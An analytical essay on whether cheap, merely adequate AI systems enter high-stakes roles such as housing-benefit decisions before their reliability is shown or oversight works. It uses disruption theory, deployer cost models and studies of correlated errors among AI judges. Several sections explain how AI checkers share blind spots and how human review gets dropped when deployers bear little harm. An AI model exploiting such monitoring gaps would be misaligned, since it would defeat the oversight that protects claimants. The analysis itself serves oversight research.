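# Good-enough thresholds and the early use of AI in high-stakes roles

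## What is low-end disruption, and what would it mean for AI?

In low-end disruption, a company enters a market with a product that is cheaper and worse than what established firms sell. It first attracts the customers who need least, then improves the product until more demanding customers want it too. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, developed the idea in the 1990s as part of his theory of disruptive innovation, which aims to explain why well-run companies lose their markets to entrants with inferior products.

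This pattern suggests a worry about AI. An AI system that costs a small fraction of a professional's fee does not have to match the professional to find buyers. If organisations settle for merely adequate systems, AI could end up deciding benefit claims or reading medical scans before anyone has shown that it does the work dependably, and before anyone can catch its mistakes. Whether this follows from Christensen's theory and whether it has happened are separate questions, and both answers depend on what the terms mean.

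### From reinforcing bar to car bodies

The usual example is steel. An integrated mill turns iron ore, coke and limestone into pig iron in a blast furnace, then turns the pig iron into steel in an oxygen furnace. A minimill instead melts scrap in an electric furnace, and it can run efficiently at a far smaller size.

Scrap varies from load to load, so the steel from early minimills varied too. According to Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation* (2014), the steel was so poor that the mills could sell it only as reinforcing bar, the rods inside concrete. The mills later learned to monitor and control the proportions of metals such as nickel and zinc in the mix, and eventually made steel good enough for cars.

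Minimills' rise took decades. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013), in *Reallocation and Technology*, traced it through US census records on individual steel plants from 1963 to 2002. Minimills made 24% of the country's hot-rolled bar in 1977, 40% in 1982, 68% in 1997 and 81% in 2002. They gained share more slowly in sheet steel, the higher-quality product. Electric furnaces could make some kinds of sheet only after technical advances that began in the mid-1980s, and minimills still had only about 15% of that market in 1997. Their share rose substantially afterwards.

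The full history is less neat. Steelmakers already used electric furnaces before the 1960s, mainly for specialty steels, so the technology was neither new nor inherently low-end. Some integrated mills also survived. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker found that the weaker plants closed and that by 2002 the remaining ones were, on average, as productive as minimills. At the start of 2025, two American companies still ran integrated mills at eight locations, while 47 companies ran 102 minimills, according to Tuck's *Iron and Steel* (2026).

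### Performance supplied and performance used

Most innovation is sustaining, meaning that it improves a product in ways existing customers already value, whether through a small refinement or a large breakthrough. Established firms usually win when competing on such improvements because they have more resources and more to lose. Disruptive innovations start out worse by the accepted measures but offer something else, such as a low price, small size or convenience.

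*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of disruption. In low-end disruption, the entrant takes an established market's least demanding customers, as minimills and discount stores did. In new-market disruption, the entrant serves people who previously went without a product because it was too expensive, scarce or inconvenient, a situation Christensen calls nonconsumption. Sony, for example, sold its transistor radio to teenagers who had no radio of their own, while the established manufacturer RCA used transistors in the markets it already served with vacuum tubes.

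The theory's standard diagram plots performance against time, with two rising lines. One shows the performance companies supply. The other, which climbs more slowly, shows the performance customers can use. Once the supply line passes above the line of use, the product has overshot, meaning it has improved beyond what customers need or will pay for. Customers differ, so each tier of the market has its own line of use. An entrant also has its own supply line, lower than the established firm's.

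As an invented example of how the lines interact, suppose the established product starts at 60 points of performance and gains 8 a year. The least demanding customers can use 42 points and mainstream customers 72, and both figures grow by 2 a year. The established product already exceeds what the least demanding customers can use. An entrant that starts at 30 points and also gains 8 a year satisfies those customers after two years, at 46 points, and mainstream customers after seven, at 86. The established product has been 30 points ahead throughout and is now at 116, but mainstream customers can't use the difference.

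MIT Sloan Management Review's *Foundations for Growth*, a guide for managers, proposes a price test for whether a product has overshot its customers' needs. If customers in a given tier will still pay extra for better functionality, reliability or convenience, the product has not overshot their needs and a cheap entrant cannot disrupt that tier. In the late 1990s, investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into online exchanges for commodities such as steel, hoping to undercut traditional distributors. But steel buyers consistently paid a premium to be sure of their supply, so the exchanges could not disrupt that market. Reliability in this case meant reliable delivery, which is much simpler than the reliability of a system that makes decisions. Still, the example shows that a product can be more than good enough on one dimension and fall short on another.

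Established firms often have good reasons to let the entrant in. The same guide gives the example of department stores, which earned a gross margin of about 40% on their stock and sold it through three times a year, for an annual return of 120% on the money tied up in it. Discounters earned about 23% but turned their stock over more than five times a year, for nearly the same return. A department store that matched the discounters' prices on paint and kitchen utensils would have earned 23% three times a year, or roughly 70%. It could earn 150% by giving the floor space to cosmetics and fashion instead. Retreating was therefore more profitable than competing on price, and it remained so each time the discounters moved up another tier.

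Some low-end entrants never move upmarket. Holiday Inn entered the hotel business at the low end in the 1950s and stayed there. Christensen explained this in Harvard Magazine by arguing that a disruptive product needs a technological core that its maker can improve and carry into better products. A cheap hotel has no such core. AI models look much more like the electric furnace, which was one, because they improve from one generation to the next.

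### Where the theory came from

Christensen wanted to know why the widely admired minicomputer makers around Boston collapsed almost together in the late 1980s. Minicomputers were smaller than mainframes and larger than desktops. Bad management seemed unlikely to explain so many failures at once. For his doctoral thesis, he collected data on every company that had ever made disk drives. He found that established firms tended to lead when an innovation improved what their customers already valued, while entrants led when it brought smaller drives that those customers did not want.

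*Disruptive Technologies* (Bower and Christensen, 1995) presented the pattern to managers, with examples from photocopiers to mechanical excavators. Christensen's book *The Innovator's Dilemma* followed in 1997. At that stage he had observed a correlation and assumed that disruptive products always took root in the lowest tier of an existing market. Cases then emerged in which the entrant's first customers had never bought the older product. In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), Christensen and Michael Raynor therefore split disruption into low-end and new-market forms. They also widened the term from disruptive "technologies" to disruptive "innovations", because the business model was often the new element.

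Christensen and colleagues hold that an innovation can be disruptive only relative to a particular firm and how it makes money. The internet, for example, was a sustaining innovation for catalogue retailers but a disruptive one for shops. By the same reasoning, an AI feature that a hospital's existing software supplier adds to its most expensive package is a sustaining innovation, even if it greatly changes how staff work.

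Popular usage is much looser. Christensen and colleagues searched publications from 1993 to 2016 and found 66,773 general-interest articles that used the language of disruption, often for any threat or change, compared with 133 in management research. How well the narrower theory fits real markets is disputed.

### Who chooses, who bears the error

A high-stakes role is one in which an error can seriously harm someone's life, health, liberty, income or legal rights. Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide claims for housing benefit. The city is the deployer, the organisation that chooses and pays for the system. The claimant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. A builder who buys low-quality steel chooses it, but the claimant didn't choose the AI system, may not know it was used, and can lose a home if it errs. The city's idea of an acceptable error rate may therefore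 differ from the claimant's or society's.

Oversight means the people, rules and institutions that can detect, stop and correct a system's errors, so an official who approves whatever the system recommends does not count. In the city's case, oversight might be a caseworker with the time and authority to reverse a decision, a tribunal that hears appeals, and an auditor who can have the system switched off.

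Reliability is consistent, predictable performance in the actual conditions of use, with limits on how bad the failures get. It is easy to confuse with accuracy. Suppose two systems each decide 1,000 claims and each get 900 right. System A gets every claim wrong when the claimant has income from self-employment, which is the case for a tenth of the caseload, and it marks those claims as uncertain. System B has a one-in-ten chance of getting any claim wrong, may give a different answer if the same claim is run again, and reports the same confidence for every claim.

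Both systems average 90% accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure part of the difference between them. They run each task several times, record the share of successes *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A system scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. System A scores 1 overall. System B, with *p* = 0.9 on every claim, scores 0.64.

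The city can send System A's 100 uncertain cases to caseworkers and let the rest through. With System B, staff would have to recheck all 1,000 claims to find the 100 errors, which would use up much of the saving that made the system attractive. System B is even worse for claimants. If it reviews someone's benefit every month and its errors are independent, that person has about a 28% chance (0.9 multiplied by itself twelve times) of going a year without a wrong decision.

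Consistency is only part of reliability, though. Without its warning marks, System A would fail every self-employed claimant without any sign of a problem and still score 1 for consistency. Rabanser and colleagues add robustness (whether performance holds up when someone rephrases a request or changes a data format), predictability (whether the system's stated confidence tracks its success) and safety, which they define narrowly as how severe the failures are. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, so a high test score does not prove that a model is reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which means that a low price does not prove unreliability.

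A less reliable AI system can still be useful if a person reviews its work. Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants while they were still imperfect, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to a person checking the code before it takes effect. They think an agent that handles 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they would not accept it working alone.

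### Four claims

The worry about cheap, adequate AI contains four claims, each of which could turn out false without the others.

1. AI enters at the cheap end. Its early buyers want it for undemanding work, or for people who had no service before, and they choose it for its price or convenience. If the early buyers were mostly demanding customers paying a premium for better results, this claim would fail.
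2. AI moves up to consequential work. Systems that began with routine tasks, or their successors, come to fill high-stakes roles.
3. It does so before reliability is shown. Deployers put a system into a high-stakes role without evidence of dependable performance in that particular use. A good average on a general test is not such evidence.
4. It does so before oversight works. When the system starts, nobody is yet able to find its errors and put them right.

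"Early entry" here means a case that fits either of the last two descriptions, and a case can fit one without the other. For example, a city that has caseworkers independently redo every decision during a trial has working oversight of a system whose reliability is still unknown. Conversely, a system with a long record of dependable decisions may leave people with no way to appeal its mistakes.

Low-end disruption can happen without early entry. The minimills began with the cheapest product and moved upmarket, but they won little of the sheet market until they could make good sheet. The World Economic Forum's *What is disruptive innovation?* summarizes a 2015 argument by Christensen and two co-authors that an entrant's lower price does not usually persuade an established firm's customers to switch until the quality has improved. AI could follow the same course. A legal drafting tool might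 start with parking fines and form letters, improve for some years, and take on eviction cases only after a published trial had compared its work with lawyers', and under a rule that a lawyer must check each filing.

AI can also enter high-stakes roles early without low-end disruption. For example, a wealthy hospital might pay a premium for the newest diagnostic model and use it on patients before anyone has tested it there.

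## When is an imperfect system good enough for the organisation that deploys it?

An organisation can be satisfied with a system that fails some of the people it decides about. How many failures it will tolerate depends on what the system saves, how much harm each error does and who bears the consequences. Disruption theory covers only part of this because it mostly deals with buyers who use the product themselves.

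### The least a buyer will accept

Ron Adner, a business strategy researcher, explained disruption from the buyer's side in *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002). His explanation depends on two thresholds that he and Levinthal had defined in *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution* (2001).

The functional threshold is the lowest performance a buyer will accept at any price. A machinist who drills high-precision parts has no use for a drill press with loose tolerances, however cheap it is. The net utility threshold is the highest price a buyer will pay for a product that only just meets the functional threshold. Two buyers who need the same performance can be willing to pay different prices because one has a larger budget, would use the product on a larger scale or already owns a substitute.

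Above the functional threshold, buyers still prefer better products, but each improvement is worth less to them than the last. Suppose a buyer would pay 100 dollars for a product that just meets the threshold, another 60 for the next 10 points of performance, and only 20 for the 10 points after that. One product is 20 points above the threshold and costs 150 dollars, while a rival is 10 points above it and costs 90. The buyer agrees that the first is better but chooses the rival, because the extra 10 points cost 60 dollars and are worth only 20. In Adner's 2002 model, two technologies compete for buyers like this one, and the cheaper one can win them while it is still inferior.

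Regulators sometimes set the functional threshold instead of buyers. Adner and Levinthal give the example of California, which required cleaner power stations than North Dakota did. A rule that no system may decide benefit claims until it has passed a certain test would work the same way, and a vendor could not get around it by lowering its price.

Buyers with a low functional threshold can still have large budgets. The first buyers of xerographic copiers were firms that made master plates for offset printing. They could profit from a machine that ordinary offices found too complex and unreliable, and Adner and Levinthal use them as an example of buyers who will pay a high price for a crude product. Early buyers of AI may likewise be willing to pay a high price for an imperfect system, which would count against the claim that AI enters at the cheap end of the market.

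### The error rate at which AI pays

When an organisation buys a system to make decisions about other people, its thresholds reflect its own costs. In the earlier example of the city that decides housing benefit claims, a decision costs c_H when a caseworker makes it and c_A when the AI system does. The share of decisions that are wrong is e_H for caseworkers and e_A for the AI system. A wrong decision does harm worth L on average. The city bears a share s of that harm, through appeals, corrections and compensation, and the claimant and others bear the rest.

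A caseworker's decision then costs the city c_H + e_H × sL, while an AI decision costs it c_A + e_A × sL. The AI system is the cheaper of the two when

e_A < e_H + (c_H − c_A) / (sL)

The right-hand side is the city's good-enough threshold. It is the human error rate plus an allowance, which is the saving per case divided by what an error costs the city. Setting s to 1 includes all the harm, which gives the threshold for society as a whole.

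Suppose a city's caseworkers cost $40 per claim and get 3% of claims wrong, while an AI system costs $2 per claim and gets 8% wrong. Suppose also that the average error does $1,500 of harm. The city could also pay a person $20 per claim to review the AI system's decisions, which would catch half of its errors.

| Option | Cost of deciding | Errors remaining | Total cost, with all harm | Cost to the city at s = 0.1 |
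|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | 40 | 3% | 85 | 44.5 |
| AI alone | 2 | 8% | 122 | 14 |
| AI with human review | 22 | 4% | 82 | 28 |

If the city bears all the harm, its threshold is 3% plus 38/1,500, or about 5.5%, and the AI system fails. If it bears a tenth of it, the threshold is 3% plus 38/150, or about 28.3%, and the system passes. The city then saves 30.5 per claim by switching from caseworkers to AI alone, while claimants and others lose 67.5.

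AI with review has the lowest total cost. But a city that bears a tenth of the harm would spend 20 per claim on review to save only 6, so it drops the reviewer. Review saves the city money only when the city bears more than a third of the harm. Caseworkers alone are never its cheapest option, so it uses the AI system whatever its share.

Dropping review is sometimes the right choice. If each error does 1,500 of harm, this reviewer is worth the money to society only while the AI system gets more than about 2.7% of claims wrong. The city bears only a tenth of the harm, so its threshold is 26.7%. When the error rate is between those two figures, the city saves money by dropping the review, even though the review is worth its cost to society.

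Further price cuts hardly matter once AI is this cheap. Making the system free would raise the threshold at s = 1 only from 5.5% to 5.7%. The stakes matter far more. If an error did 150,000 of harm and the city bore all of it, the system's error rate could exceed the human rate by only about 0.03 of a percentage point. But if the city bore only a hundredth of that harm, the threshold would return to 5.5%. Liability law matters because high stakes make a deployer careful only to the extent that it pays for the harm.

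The share can even be negative, because the city keeps the money when it wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant never appeals. The formula gives no upper limit for such errors, so any limit has to come from the city's own standards or from an outside rule. The formula also assumes that a caseworker would otherwise decide the claim. If the alternative is no service at all, the AI system only has to do less harm than the lack of service would.

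### The choice a worker makes

Workers may not follow their organisation's official decision about how to use AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking the result. The worker weighs the reward for success and the penalty for failure against the effort involved. The institution has more at stake in the result and takes only part of the worker's effort into account.

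In the paper's illustrative settings, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. A success is worth 8 units to the worker and 14 to the institution, a failure loses them 6 and 12, and the institution counts 30% of the worker's effort as a loss of its own. A worker who cannot spot the AI's errors, and for whom doing the task by hand takes 2 units of effort, can expect 2.5 from manual work and 3.1 from unchecked AI. The institution can expect 6.9 from manual work and 4.9 from unchecked AI. The worker therefore hands the task to the AI, which leaves the institution 2 units worse off on average.

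The change is abrupt. With these numbers, a worker for whom the task takes 1.3 units of effort does everything by hand, while one for whom it takes 1.5 hands everything over to the AI. Huang and colleagues prove that such jumps do not depend on the particular numbers, so a small improvement in AI can end manual work or checking all at once. A better AI therefore makes some workers' work less valuable to the institution. The proof covers rational workers in a simplified setting and does not estimate how many real workers behave this way, but it shows that checking can become careless even when workers are acting rationally.

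### Losses and error rates the city cannot see in advance

The formula uses the average harm per error, which a trial can underestimate when disasters are rare. Suppose each of the AI system's errors costs 500, and one in a thousand costs a further million. The average is then 1,500. A trial of 1,000 claims would contain about 80 errors, and the chance that none of them is a disaster is about 92%. In that case the system would appear to cost society 42 per claim, well below the caseworker's 85, when its true cost is 122. A deployer too small to pay a million in damages also bears a smaller share of the harm from the worst errors than from ordinary ones.

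An organisation that bears the losses from a system's errors may still fail to foresee them. In 2021 the property company Zillow closed its business of buying homes at prices guided by an algorithm. The algorithm had systematically overvalued houses as the market shifted, and Zillow bore the losses because it owned those houses.

The timing of errors also matters. At 1,000 claims a month, an 8% error rate means 960 errors a year. These could be spread evenly at 80 a month, or a faulty update could cause all 960 in a single month. The formula gives the same result for both patterns. An appeals tribunal that can hear 100 cases a month would keep up with the steady flow, but it would need almost ten months to clear the backlog from the faulty update, and some claimants would lose their homes in the meantime.

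A deployer also has to estimate the error rate, and it has less reason to do this carefully if it bears less of the harm. If the city tests the AI system on 100 claims and finds 8 errors, the true rate plausibly lies between about 4% and 15%. A city that bears all the harm can't tell from this whether the system meets its 5.5% threshold. Even if errors kept appearing at the same rate, it would need more than 300 claims with known right answers to show that the system falls short. A city that bears a tenth of the harm can already tell that the system is good enough, because the whole range lies far below its 28.3% threshold. Shifting harm onto others therefore weakens the reason to test as well as the reason to review, and gives the deployer a motive to start using the system before anyone has shown that it is reliable.

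### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Human review is expensive at 20 per claim, so the organisation could instead have a second AI system check the first. Suppose this costs 1 per claim. If the second system caught half the errors, the total cost would fall to 63, the lowest of any option so far. If it caught only a tenth, because it tended to make the same mistakes as the first, the total would be 111, which is more than using caseworkers would cost. The total is lower than with human review if the second system catches more than about 34% of the errors.

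Evidence on how far AI systems share their errors comes mainly from AI "judges", models that decide which of two answers is better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten judges, made by giving each of five small models two styles of instruction. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges: *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation. By that measure, the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

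Better models shared more of their errors. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each 91–93% accurate. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote among the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single judge. On a set of comparisons about safety, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, below the models' individual average of 71%.

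Adding weaker models made the group more independent, since the leading models shared few errors with the small ones. A majority vote among six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time on the main test, slightly less often than the vote among the three leading models, but it was right 71.3% of the time on the safety comparisons, compared with 68% for those three. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share before relying on their agreement.

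Other studies report similar overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by Jev, a different kind of model that also scores work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Part of that correlation comes from how the error is calculated. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so the errors of cautious forecasters would correlate even if the forecasters had nothing else in common.

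*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a more general objection. Two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree more often than chance predicts, even if they have no flaw in common. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the small models' results, the correlation among leading models hardly changed on their main test. A checker that fails on the hard claims can't help the city with them, whether it fails because of an inherited flaw or because the claims are difficult.

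At s = 0.1, an AI checker that catches only a tenth of the errors still pays for itself, because it costs 1 per claim and saves the city 1.2. The city could then truthfully say that a second system checks every decision, even though the checker misses nine errors in ten.

### Quality that stays hidden after use

Economists call something a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair may never learn whether it needed the new part. Much professional work is similar. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) applies the idea to AI-supported knowledge work, where people may be unable to tell whether the work is correct "even after use" unless an expert evaluates it. It also says that better evaluation tools should ease the problem where it exists only because nobody has invested in such tools.

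Benefit decisions are partly credence goods for the city that makes them, because it never learns of some of its errors. It finds out when wrongly refused claimants appeal, but some give up instead, and people whose claims are wrongly approved rarely complain. If only half of all errors come to light, a city that pays in full for every known error behaves as if it bore half the harm. The highest error rate it will accept then rises from 5.5% to about 8.1%, just enough to allow the AI system, which has an error rate of 8%. This can happen even when the city acts in good faith and the law has no gaps.

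The price test for overshoot is also unreliable when buyers cannot judge quality. Under this test, customers who stop paying extra for performance are taken to have more of it than they need. Steel buyers could tell when a delivery was late, so what they would pay for dependable supply reflected its value to them. A buyer who cannot tell a careful legal opinion from a careless one may refuse to pay more for the careful one, even though the difference matters a great deal. The test can then indicate overshoot in a market where buyers still need better quality.

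Experts don't always agree on whether a system's work is good enough. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had professionals compare pieces of work from 44 occupations without being told which came from people and which from AI. Two experts who judged the same comparison agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. For work like this, any single error rate depends partly on who judges the work.

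### Will checking stay expensive?

In the invented example, the reviewer costs more than the AI system. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this imbalance will spread through the economy as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do any intellectual work that people do. The title of Wu's later talk, *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (2026), summarises the argument.

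Catalini and colleagues compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of verifying the result. The first falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The second depends on people, and equals an expert's wage multiplied by the time until the truth about the result emerges, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while an investor in new companies may wait years. According to the theory, chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because people can check the results in seconds.

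A task is safe to automate if AI does it for less than a person's wage and verification costs less than the deployer is willing to spend. If only the wage condition holds, the task falls into the paper's "Runaway Risk Zone", where using AI is profitable but checking its work is not. Tasks that AI cannot yet do cheaply stay with people, regardless of what verification costs.

In the housing example, review costs 20 per claim and saves the city at most 60 if the city bears all the harm (s = 1), or 6 if it bears a tenth (s = 0.1). The same claims, AI system and reviewer are therefore in the safe zone in the first case and the risk zone in the second. Catalini and colleagues derive the general result that deployers' effort on verification approaches zero as their share of the harm does. If buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, the cheaper unchecked work drives checked work out of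 the market. But Catalini and colleagues expect organisations to keep hiring expert checkers where failures are costly to the deployer, as in healthcare, finance and defence.

This part of the argument is persuasive and does not depend on any assumption about AGI. The larger claim, that people's ability to verify will fall further and further behind what AI can do, rests on assumptions that are easier to dispute.

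In the theory, verification remains scarce partly because of how the term is defined. When a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer writes an automatic test, the theory reclassifies it as execution, so only checks that nobody has yet automated count as verification. The model does not show how much work will stay beyond automatic checking, which is an empirical question. The paper itself gives mathematical proofs and protein structures as cases where checking an answer is far easier than finding it.

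The model also assumes that unverified AI work adds nothing to output, even when the AI does exactly what people intended and causes no damage. That assumption is too severe. If the city's AI system got 4% of claims wrong instead of 8%, using it without any review would cost society 62 per claim, compared with 85 for a caseworker. A properly measured average can show that a system is worth using even when nobody checks each result.

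Treating delay as a cost is also questionable. An expert may need ten minutes to assess a business plan whose success will take five years to judge. The formula counts all five years, on the grounds that the expert stays responsible until the outcome is known. That makes sense for someone who guarantees the result, but it overstates the cost of a useful early check.

Checking AI work takes substantial time, but can take much less than doing the task. In Patwardhan and colleagues' GDPval study, tasks took a professional seven hours on average, and a grader needed over an hour to compare finished versions. As a rough guide, if checking an AI draft takes one hour and redoing the task takes seven, trying the AI first saves time whenever more than one draft in seven is acceptable. If half the drafts are acceptable, the average task takes 4.5 hours. At 95%, it takes 1.35 hours, about three-quarters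 of which is checking. As the AI improves, an organisation can therefore save a larger share of the remaining time by not checking. The GDPval tasks were well specified and could be completed by one person at a computer, so work that depends on local knowledge may take longer to check.

Catalini and colleagues make two further claims about the future supply of checking. They expect human expertise to decline because AI takes over the junior work through which people acquire it, and they cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall is evidence of fewer junior jobs, but it does not yet show that senior staff have become worse at spotting errors. They also assume that AI checkers greatly increase the rate at which systems drift from what people intend, because checker and system share blind spots. The judge experiments support the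 claim that blind spots are shared, but they do not show that a flawed checker is worse than none, unless its presence leads people to stop looking for errors themselves.

An imperfect system can also create work for people outside the organisation that deploys it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) observes that an author structures a scientific argument once, but every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Likewise, a city that issues unexplained decisions leaves each claimant, adviser and tribunal to work out the reasons. A letter setting out the evidence and the rule applied would make the decision easier for all of them to check.

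Finally, when checking is expensive, organisations may slow their use of AI rather than leave it unsupervised. Catalini thinks that limits confining AI to an assistant's role are unlikely to survive competitive pressure, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where he works. But *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a study of voice-driven AI at work, reports that regulated sectors have hesitated to adopt such tools throughout their operations because they cannot know the full cost of checking in advance. Where every output must be checked before release, checking also limits how fast work can proceed. According to a derivation in *NOVA* (2026), when verification in automated scientific discovery costs far more than generation, the number of discoveries depends mainly on how many candidates the system can verify, so generating more adds little.

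## Does disruption theory imply that AI enters high-stakes work early?

Christensen's own writing mostly suggests that disruption theory does not imply early entry into high-stakes work. The main reason is that, as already mentioned, mainstream customers wait until a cheaper product is good enough before they switch to it (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, 2015). When Netflix started in 1997, it sent films by post, which took several days. That suited film buffs and online shoppers, but most customers of Blockbuster, the video rental chain, picked new releases on impulse, and Netflix appealed to them only once it could stream.

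The same article describes convenient-care clinics, which follow standard protocols to diagnose and treat a small but growing number of disorders. An AI system that followed the same path would begin with work where mistakes do little harm, and a hospital would give it harder cases only as it became good enough for them.

### Reliability before price

*The Innovator's Dilemma* contains a more specific prediction, the "buying hierarchy", which Christensen took from the consultancy Windermere Associates. Buyers first choose a product on functionality, or whether it can do the job at all. Once two or more products can, buyers choose the most reliable one. When several are more reliable than buyers need, they choose on convenience, and finally on price.

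Disk drives for desktop computers went through a similar sequence. By 1988 both sizes of drive on the market held enough data, so computer makers began to care about physical size and paid 20% more per megabyte for the smaller drive. Each cubic inch saved was worth $4.72 to them in 1986 but only six cents by 1989. They then paid more for reliability until the average time between failures approached a million hours, after which drive makers competed on price.

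According to the hierarchy, a cheap product that fails too often shouldn't win, because buyers are still paying for reliability. Christensen even expected disruptive products to be more reliable than the ones they replaced, since they were usually simpler. Once hydraulic excavators had large enough buckets, building contractors switched to them for their reliability, even though the older cable-operated machines could move more earth. AI models may not follow this order. They are already cheap and convenient, but Rabanser and colleagues found that their reliability has improved much less than their accuracy.

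Christensen also gave advice that favours launching early. Companies that kept a disruptive technology in the laboratory until it suited mainstream customers did worse than companies that found buyers for it as it was. The minimill company Nucor, for example, sold its first thin-slab sheet steel to customers who didn't mind surface blemishes. The advice is harmless when the buyers who accept the defects are also the people affected by them.

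### The case for early entry

To conclude that AI will enter high-stakes work early because it enters markets as a cheap option, we need four more premises. The first is that an organisation chooses the system while other people suffer from its errors. The second is that even the cheapest part of a high-stakes service is high-stakes. The third is that buyers notice price and speed long before they notice rare failures. The fourth is that organisations that wait for proof of reliability lose out to competitors. If all four hold, AI is likely to take on high-stakes roles before anyone has shown that it is reliable.

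Christensen's quality condition protects the people a product could harm if they are also its customers, because they can wait until it is good enough. A benefit claimant is not the customer and so lacks this protection. As the housing example showed, a city that bears little of the harm will accept a far higher error rate than society should.

But errors often harm deployers too, through lawsuits, appeals and lost reputation. Some deployers also have aims other than saving money. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* points out that Christensen assumed managers try to maximise shareholder value, which poorly describes non-profits and regulated utilities. An expert on higher education cited community colleges, whose mission of giving people access often conflicts with cutting costs. A benefits agency might likewise turn down a cheap system out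 of duty to claimants.

Liability can also fall on someone who did not choose the system. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter recalls a question from Michelle Mello, a Stanford expert on health law. Suppose a doctor has to check an AI system's advice, and the system is right twenty times in a row and then badly wrong. Is it fair that the doctor gets sued? A hospital that can pass liability to its doctors also has less reason to be careful about which systems it adopts.

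The cheap end of the market is different in law and medicine than in steel. Buyers of reinforcing bar paid little because they needed less from the steel, but a poor defendant facing prison pays little because he has no money, and he needs a good defence as much as a rich one does. A system that enters at the bottom of such a market is in a high-stakes role from the start, without having to move upmarket first. Plante (2023), in *ChatGPT and health care*, suggests using a chatbot to offer mental health support to people who cannot get therapy, though it is not as good as a therapist. People in crisis could well be among its first users.

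An entrant could still sort the work by seriousness instead of by the client's income. It could help poor tenants fill in forms long before it advised them on fighting an eviction. Hogg (2024), in *Why Jobs to Be Done Theory is helpful when evaluating GenAI's use*, asks how generative AI might handle minor medical needs so that patients with more serious ones have better access to a person they trust. This plan is sensible, but it depends on identifying the serious cases correctly. If a system mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, the patient can be harmed before any doctor sees the case.

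Buyers' neglect of rare failures has a precedent in accounting software. Scott Cook, the founder of Intuit, realised that 85% of American companies were too small to employ an accountant. Existing programs made users record every transaction twice, which left an audit trail, but the owners who kept the books didn't know what an audit trail was. Intuit's QuickBooks dropped the requirement and took 70% of the market within two years. Christensen thought this simplification was sound, because merchants had invented double entry to catch arithmetic mistakes, which computers rarely make. But an audit trail also lets someone else reconstruct what happened, and customers who have never needed that are unlikely to pay for it.

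A small buyer can miss rare disasters in ordinary use, just as the city could in its trial. Suppose an AI system makes a disastrous error once in 2,000 cases, and a law office uses it on 300 cases a year. The office has an 86% chance of seeing no disaster in its first year. If the vendor has 1,000 such clients, its system would cause about 150 disasters in that year, but only someone who collects reports from all the offices would know this. Disk drive buyers could pay for reliability partly because their industry had a standard measure of it, so they did not have to wait for their own drives to fail.

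The premise about competition has the most support from Christensen's successors. Arnett (2026), in *What actually determines AI's impact on humanity?*, argues that many of the AI risks people fear come from companies behaving rationally in a system that rewards speed and scale over caution. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald describe a related pressure at the bottom of a market, which several entrants usually share, protected by the established firms' high prices. When those firms leave, the entrants have to undercut one another, and the survivors escape by moving upmarket. In this account, however, they move upmarket by improving the product.

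Some customers also pay more for a cautious supplier. In *Wars at home and abroad* (2026), Arnett discusses how the AI company Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Arnett attributes the refusal to a governance structure that can override commercial pressure and to business customers who pay a premium for a careful supplier. Arnett offered this explanation after the event, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast. Within hours of the loss, OpenAI announced an agreement to replace Anthropic, which suggests that one supplier's restraint may do little to stop a determined buyer.

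These premises depend on one another. Competition is dangerous mainly where errors are hidden or harm someone other than the deployer. If deployers bore the full consequences of errors and learned of them quickly, competition would push them towards reliable systems, as it did the computer makers.

### Can surgery be too safe?

Low-end disruption also requires overshoot, and it is unclear whether a high-stakes service can overshoot its users' needs. An MIT Sloan Management Review article that studied 77 of Christensen's examples drew on interviews with industry experts. When asked whether surgery had overshot patients' needs before endoscopy came along, a doctor who studies the business of health care replied, "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk of death?" Another expert wondered what it would mean for food to be too healthy or education too effective.

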